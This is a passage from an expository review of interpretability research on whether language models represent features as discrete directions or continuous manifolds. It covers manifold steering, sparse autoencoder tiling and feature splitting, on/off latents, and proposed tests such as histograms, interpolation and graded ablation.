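*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory that covers both continuous and discrete features. It defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as all the dates in a year. It assumes that each value has its own direction, and that a small change in the value produces a small change in the direction. The directions therefore have the same basic shape as the set of values. A range of values gives a curve,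 a cycle gives a loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points.

A second assumption is that the cosine similarity between nearby directions decreases with the squared distance between their values. The length of any path along the curve is then proportional to the distance it represents, however much the curve bends. The ripples in Claude's curve would not distort lengths measured along the curve, although they do distort the straight-line distance between points.

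Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but recent years were further apart. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the distance between years on a logarithmic scale, counting back from 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the logarithmic scale after evenly spaced years had failed to fit, so the result needs checking on other models. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns whole passages into vectors, dates formed a loop and the corresponding correlation was 0.97. Colours also formed a loop, but distances along it fitted less well.

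They also give a reason for bending that is unrelated to noise. Suppose a later layer has to respond mainly to middle values of a quantity z between 0 and 1. If the representation contains only z, a linear function of it can only rise or fall steadily. If the representation also contains z², the layer can compute z − z², which peaks at 0.5. Extra dimensions therefore let later layers compute more functions in a single linear step.

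The statistics of text can produce the same shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. Word-embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, learn vectors whose dot products reflect these frequencies. A table whose entries depend only on the interval between two months is a sum of waves. The slowest pair of waves places the months on a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it.

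Karkada and colleagues report that these predictions match large language models. The months also still formed a circle in their word embeddings after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which influences word statistics more widely. For example, it affects how often a month appears near "snow" or "harvest", so the months' positions do not depend only on months appearing together.

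*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, including that of major and minor chords. It derives the circle of fifths, which puts C major next to G major, from the ways musicians can transpose and invert chords. But there are finitely many chords, and none lies partway between C major and G major, so the positions between chords on this circle need not represent anything. The same is true of the rings of words in the networks of Prieto and colleagues.

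### Steering along a curve

Researchers often change a model's behaviour by *steering*, which usually means moving an activation vector in a straight line. If the model represents a quantity on a curve, a straight line between two points on the curve leaves it, so moving along the curve should work better. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, with questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. They averaged the activation vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in their natural order. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities.

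Steering from one day to another along the first curve moved the most likely answer through the days in between. With steering in a straight line, the answer often jumped past those days, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. Across the four tasks, steering along the curve produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than straight-line steering did, by a measure of distance between probability distributions.

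The distances between answers also matched better along the curves. This table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of outputs:

| Task | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

However, separate features could produce much of this. Suppose each weekday had its own perpendicular direction. A curve through Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday would still pass through the days in order, because the researchers supplied the order. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be half Monday and half Thursday, with no Tuesday or Wednesday component, so the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. If two curves pass through the same points in the same order at roughly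 even intervals, distances along them will be highly correlated whatever the points represent. Fitting a curve through the names of seven fruits in an arbitrary order would be a useful control.

The correlations for straight-line distances are better evidence that the model itself represents the order. If the days were all equally far apart, the correlation for weekdays would be near zero instead of 0.89. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that most of the probability the model gave to wrong answers went to neighbours of the right one. So the model represents the order of the days, but this doesn't establish that it represents anything between them.

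They also searched in the opposite direction, for changes to the activation vector that would move the outputs smoothly from one answer to another. The resulting paths were closer to the fitted curve than straight lines were, although the fit for ages was only moderate. This test has the same limitation, because the outputs had to pass through the answers in a known order.

Another experiment used a quantity that is continuous in the data. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives up and down a valley. The vectors for different positions of the car formed a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along this curve, the predicted image showed the car moving smoothly uphill. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

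The network's outputs here were images instead of choices from a fixed list, so the smooth movement is good evidence of a continuous code. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between the two curves, but this adds little evidence because they calculated the "outputs" in this case from distances between activation vectors. But a continuous input does not guarantee a continuous code. The 3D model that Miao and colleagues studied also received continuous positions, and its latents seemed to mark separate regions, although the evidence was indirect.

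### Are latents and curves two descriptions of one object?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten latents and the curve are "dual" descriptions of Claude's character count. One can state the count by listing which latents are active and how strongly, or by giving a position on the curve. Apart from small reconstruction errors, both describe the same activation vectors, so a given change to those vectors must have the same effect under either description.

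If the ten latents correspond to separate features of the model, then some counts are special, and we would expect activation vectors to cluster around ten directions, or later layers to respond in about ten steps. If the curve is the better description, then no count is special. The vectors should change steadily along the curve, and a different set of overlapping ranges would describe them equally well.

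The discrete and continuous interpretations also differ on whether the strengths of the latents carry information about the count. Suppose the latents for 35–55 and 45–65 characters are both active. If they are on/off features, this shows only that the count is between 45 and 55, whereas in a continuous representation their relative strengths also show where in that range the count lies.

A rough calculation shows how much the strengths could matter. With two latents active at most counts, ten on/off latents would divide 150 counts into about ten intervals of 15 characters. Guessing the middle of each interval gives a typical error of 15/√12 ≈ 4.3 characters. Adding this in quadrature to the five-character error already in the representation gives about 6.6 characters. If the model uses the strengths, replacing the latents with on/off versions should therefore make Claude's line breaks noticeably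 less accurate.

The evidence favours the continuous description for this quantity. The average vectors form a smooth curve, and the slight kinks appear only in the version rebuilt from latents. The curve also explains the boundary heads more simply, because one rotation replaces a long list of interactions between count latents and width latents. The researchers call the extra effort of working with many separate pieces a "complexity tax". After finding one boundary head, they also correctly predicted that there would have to be others.

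On the other hand, they found the curve only by using the latents as a guide. Their earlier attempts, which started with linear probes for a single direction, had failed. Crosscoders of different sizes also divided the counts into similar ranges, so the ranges may not be entirely arbitrary.

This equivalence doesn't settle the matter for other features, because a trivial version of it is easy to construct. One can draw a curve through any list of directions, including those for Barack Obama, Madrid and Peyton Manning, and cover any curve with enough short ranges. But the curve through those three directions would be useless, because no input falls between them and later layers would have no use for the points in between.

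A continuous description adds information when real inputs fall between the named values and later layers respond to the difference. Character counts and the position of the simulated car meet both conditions reasonably well. Models use the order of weekdays for arithmetic, but no inputs appear to fall between one day and the next, so the circle describes how separate features are arranged. The equivalence therefore resolves the dispute for finely graded quantities, but not for every ordered list, nor for unordered features such as named entities.

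Some continuous features may not look like quantities at first. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a structure that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE latents that reconstruct this structure have labels such as words beginning with "Port". The labels and the rhyme order describe the same vectors, but someone reading only the labels would miss the order.

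Goodfire cites examples of curved structure in language, image and genomic models and calls the evidence "abundant and undeniable", but these examples do not show what share of features are continuous. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2. The circles for days, months and years were among the 28 highest-scoring groups, but the researchers found few other multidimensional features they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

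## Could the discreteness come from the tools that find features?

Much of the evidence for separate features comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE can only represent an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from its dictionary, so it returns a list of directions whether or not the network has separate features. We can see how much this matters by giving an SAE data that contain no separate items.

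### Eight latents on a circle

Suppose the data are points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, like hues on a colour wheel. The SAE has eight latents, with directions 45 degrees apart. Its loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 0.2 for each active latent.

Two neighbouring latents can rebuild any point exactly, with a total loss of 0.4. A single latent can rebuild only the part of the vector along its own direction. If the point is at an angle φ from that direction, the latent takes the value cos φ and leaves a squared error of sin² φ. No point is more than 22.5 degrees from the nearest direction, so the error is at most 0.15 and the total loss at most 0.35. Using one latent therefore always gives a lower loss, so each latent is active on one 45-degree arc and inactive everywhere else.

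A researcher looking at the hues that activate each latent might label the latents "red", "orange", "yellow" and so on. The labels would be accurate, but the boundaries between colors would come from the SAE. Rotating all eight directions by 10 degrees would give different boundaries and exactly the same loss.

With a larger dictionary, the arcs get narrower. These figures assume an encoder that always finds the cheapest combination of latents:

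| Latents | Arc on which each is active | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 127° (overlapping) | 0.32 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.25 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.21 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained real SAEs on a circle and found the same kind of tiling. They penalised the sum of the latents' values, which favours narrow arcs less strongly than penalising the number of active latents. To rebuild the points exactly, the latents' values must sum to 1.27 on average with four evenly spaced directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. In their experiments, the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

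*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If the data have at least as many dimensions around some point as the SAE may have active latents, the SAE cannot reconstruct the data accurately without switching to different latents for nearby points. On the circle, both numbers are 1. The paper also estimates that a language model's activation vectors vary in more dimensions as a text goes on, while most SAEs are designed for the same sparsity throughout. Artificial boundaries may therefore be more common late in a text.

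### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries also produce narrower latents in language models, an effect researchers call *feature splitting*. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did.

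One of the three base64 latents preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third seemed to follow no clear rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and found ordinary text. So splitting can reveal a distinction the model really makes. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries merge similar ones.

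On the circle, however, splitting never reaches a final set of latents. Splitting can also go too far when the underlying features are discrete. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) gives an example with two on/off features, which we can take to be "in French" and "about food". An SAE could learn one latent for each, and both would be active on a French recipe. It could instead learn "French only", "food only" and "French and food", and never need more than one active latent at a time. The paper proposes choosing the dictionary that describes the data in the fewest bits. That dictionary has a separate latent for "French and food" only if the two features occur together often enough.

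Shi and colleagues report a more extreme toy case, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. A low SAE loss is therefore poor evidence that the latents match the features.

Splitting doesn't show that a network lacks the broader concept either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, even if the network represents them. The training objective also matters. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), SAEs trained to preserve the model's output had directions that were less similar to one another than those of SAEs trained only to rebuild activation vectors, which is a sign of less splitting.

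Later work has not found the final list of features that Bricken and colleagues conjectured. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained second-level SAEs on the directions of other SAEs' latents to break those directions down further. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, a third of the larger dictionary represents new concepts. If the dictionary grew from 10,000 latents to 20,000, about 6,700 would represent new concepts, and the other 13,300 would cover much the same concepts as the original 10,000. Larger SAEs therefore find new concepts and also divide the old ones more finely.

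### How many latents can one curve absorb?

An SAE with a limited number of latents can use each one either to divide a common curve more finely or to learn a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues worked out when dividing the curve lowers the loss more. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that frequency falls quickly down the list, while a small β means that extra latents keep lowering the loss on a feature even when it already has many.

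If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N, its number of latents. If β is smaller, the number of features grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, even though just the most common feature was a manifold. This could be another reason Anthropic's SAE had no latents for most of San Francisco's coffee shops.

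The shape of the data partly determines whether real SAEs are in this situation. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions when every point was equally far from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. These latents act as graded coordinates instead of dividing the sphere into small regions.

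A likely reason is that the encoder has a fixed threshold. A latent that responds only to dot products above 0.46 selects a 45-degree arc among points at distance 0.5 but a 153-degree arc at distance 2, so no single threshold works for both. Since features in real models probably vary in strength, this is the best argument that curves do not absorb most of an SAE's latents. But Michaud and colleagues tested only SAEs with fixed thresholds. An SAE that keeps the k largest latents on each input might still tile the curve.

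They also looked for tiling in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. When 24 latents tile a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so heavy tiling of a simple curve should produce many close neighbours. Few latents had a neighbour that close. In the SAE they examined in detail, those neighbours never activated, so the pairs were not tiling anything.

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they know neither exponent for real features. Their estimate of α from how often latents activate does not help, because it would make α negative. They measured slopes of 0.57 and 0.74, and in their formula the slope equals 1 + α.

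### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can also represent a curve without cutting it up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat an activation vector as a sum of points on a few manifolds, where a manifold may be a ray, a curve or a surface. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent one:

- In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of latents is active at every point, and their values change smoothly, like coordinates.
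- In *shattering*, each latent covers its own region, with hardly any overlap, as in the circle with eight latents.
- In *dilution*, many latents cover overlapping regions, and the SAE uses more of them than the manifold's dimensions require.

They tested this on synthetic data that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Their SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input. The shapes shattered with fewer active latents and became diluted with more. The same continuous data can therefore look like separate items or smooth coordinates, depending on the sparsity setting the researcher chooses.

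Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperature, colour, years and weekdays. None achieved compact capture. Rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which is consistent with dilution. In Goodfire's informal account of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of the temperature range, and another for extreme heat covers the other.

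For weekdays, the regions had different shapes in different types of SAE, so at least the boundaries came partly from the tool. The latents for years are harder to attribute to arbitrary tiling. Some responded to years with the same last digit, and others to years in the same decade. This division matches how people write years, and the model may well use it.

Because Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts they expected to vary continuously, their results don't show what share of a model's features are continuous. But their work suggests one reason why Engels and colleagues, who grouped latents by direction, found so few multidimensional features. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents by which ones activated together and which excluded each other. In a small comparison, with three latents from each of three manifolds, this method separated the manifolds much better than similarity of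 direction did. They also used it to find a structure they had not been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

### Rounding latents to on and off

If features are on or off, an SAE whose latents can only be 0 or 1 should work almost as well as an ordinary SAE. When Quirke and colleagues inserted such SAEs into a language model, the model's predictions were worse than with ordinary SAEs. The average on/off latent was easier to interpret, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it activated. Some on/off latents activated extremely often and had no clear meaning, including one active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent in the comparison was active on more than 10%.

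They suspect that these latents carry the information that ordinary SAEs store in low values. For example, one ordinary latent seemed to respond to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range but to all sorts of text below that, so its graded value mixed several meanings.

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) also trained on/off latents, with a penalty on latents that are active often or together. On synthetic vectors made from a known number of independent on/off features, the method correctly estimated how many bits the data contained. On language models, the reconstruction error was still notable. They reduce it by combining several on/off latents into one graded value. They also acknowledge that their method may split a continuous attribute such as colour into several latents.

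The error added by rounding a latent's active values to a constant does not show whether features are discrete or graded in value. In the circle with eight latents, the underlying quantity is continuous, but each latent's value stays between 0.92 and 1 whenever it is active, so rounding raises the average squared error only from 0.0498 to 0.0504. In the pentagon, the features are on/off, but the SAE gave the same feature a value of 0.69 or 1, depending on whether its neighbour was active.

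Gao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by rounding single coordinates of their weight-sparse models instead of SAE latents. They observed informally that some coordinates seemed unsuited to two values but were still understandable. The coordinate for nested lists took one value outside a list, another inside one list and a third inside two. Other coordinates grew continuously through the text, which let the model pay more attention to recent tokens. The same small model can evidently have both discrete and graded values.

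### Does finding many features show that networks use nothing else?

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised a broader objection in his 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis. But finding more examples adds little support for the strong one, because a method that looks for directions will mostly find directions.

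He also doubts that a longer list of latents means we understand the model better. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination. Every label would be correct, but the list wouldn't show how the model combines colour and shape.

Knowledge may also be *tacit*, a term Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has tacit knowledge if it reliably follows a rule without containing anything that represents the rule. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without having a feature for "knights move like this". AlphaZero, a program that plays chess partly by searching through future positions, may choose a move because of a long search. Some variable presumably records the choice, but the reasons may not be stored anywhere.

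Facts about coffee shops may be tacit in this sense, in which case no SAE will find a latent for each shop, however large its dictionary. Tacit knowledge isn't necessarily continuous, though, and Smith argues only against treating the list of features as complete.

The best reply is that an incomplete list of features can still contain real ones. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activation vectors gets no information about how those vectors affect the model's output, so testing the latents' effect on the output is an independent check. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for the word "the" in machine-learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and that a latent for algebra and topology raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also cites several studies in which researchers controlled a model's output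 through latents. Smith accepts much of this. In the comments on his essay, he mentions the refusal direction and Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic strengthened one latent.

Similar latents also recur across models. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their model from different random starting weights. The median correlation between a latent's activity and that of its closest match in the other copy was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. A tool that generated features at random would not produce such agreement.

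The reply is a good answer to the suspicion that latents mean nothing, but a weaker answer to the circle example. Adding the direction for one arc would push a point towards that arc, which is also a specific effect. If some hues were more common than others, the data might lead two SAEs to put their boundaries in similar places. Specific effects and agreement between models show that the directions have meaning, but not that the network treats them as separate items. Evidence from the network's own parts, such as the neurons for popular entities that Yona and colleagues found, does not depend on an SAE.

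The reply also doesn't apply equally to every latent. Quirke and colleagues grouped latents by how well a short description predicted their activity, then removed one group at a time. Removing either of the two most interpretable groups affected the model's loss noticeably more than removing any of the others. Among those other groups, how well a description predicted a latent's activity was almost unrelated to its causal importance.

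### Tests that do not assume the answer

A better test should allow for evidence of either discrete or continuous features. One option is to plot a histogram of a feature's values over many inputs. An on/off feature should give two humps, one around 0 and one around 1, each blurred by interference. The histogram should use the plain dot product with the feature's direction, because an SAE's encoder sets small values to zero, which can create a gap even if the feature is continuous.

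Rare features are hard to test this way. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, an inactive feature gives a reading above 1 on about four inputs in 10,000. If the feature is present on only two inputs in 10,000, false readings above 1 outnumber real ones, and the second hump disappears. Two humps can also come from a continuous quantity. If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and projected onto a line through its centre, 29% of them land within 0.1 of either end, but only 6% land within 0.1 of the middle. Plotting two directions together would show a ring rather than separate clusters.

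*Interpolation* moves an activation vector in small steps from one feature to another and records the model's output at each step. If a vector halfway between "cold" and "hot" makes the model answer "warm", the halfway point probably has its own meaning. If the model instead splits its probability between "cold" and "hot", the point is more likely a mixture of two separate features. A smooth change in the probabilities doesn't distinguish these cases, because a softmax would produce one between any two directions. Bhalla and colleagues found a smooth change when they moved vectors from Wednesday to Thursday, but there is also no day between the two that the model could have given as an answer.

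A straight path may also leave the curve, so real inputs with intermediate meanings are better where they exist. For example, Gupta and colleagues used clock times with weekdays.

In *graded ablation*, researchers weaken a feature step by step and check whether its effect changes gradually or all at once. This is the most direct test of whether a feature's effect is discrete. It needs controls, such as random directions and an error measure that does not start out flat, as the 3D ablation curves and activation plateaus described earlier show. Even a sudden jump would not show that the feature's values on real inputs are either on or off. If the direction covers one arc of a circle, removing it also moves the vector towards the centre, where no real input lies. A jump there may only reflect how the model handles unfamiliar vectors.

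Finally, researchers can check whether a tool recovers features that they already know. The SAE could return the same dictionary for two different data sets, one spread over the whole circle and one with only eight points, in the directions of the eight latents. It would reconstruct the eight points perfectly and explain 95% of the variance on the full circle. That difference is easy to miss in a real model, where Bhalla and colleagues counted an SAE as good enough to study if it explained more than 85% of the variance.

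In a harder version, researchers would train one network on a task that depends on a category and another on a task that depends on a continuous quantity, then ask someone to tell which is which from the SAE latents alone. If that person can't, separate latents in a language model provide little evidence about whether its features are discrete. A correct answer would be harder to generalise to language models, because a tool that works on a small network with a few known features may still fail on a model with millions of unknown ones.
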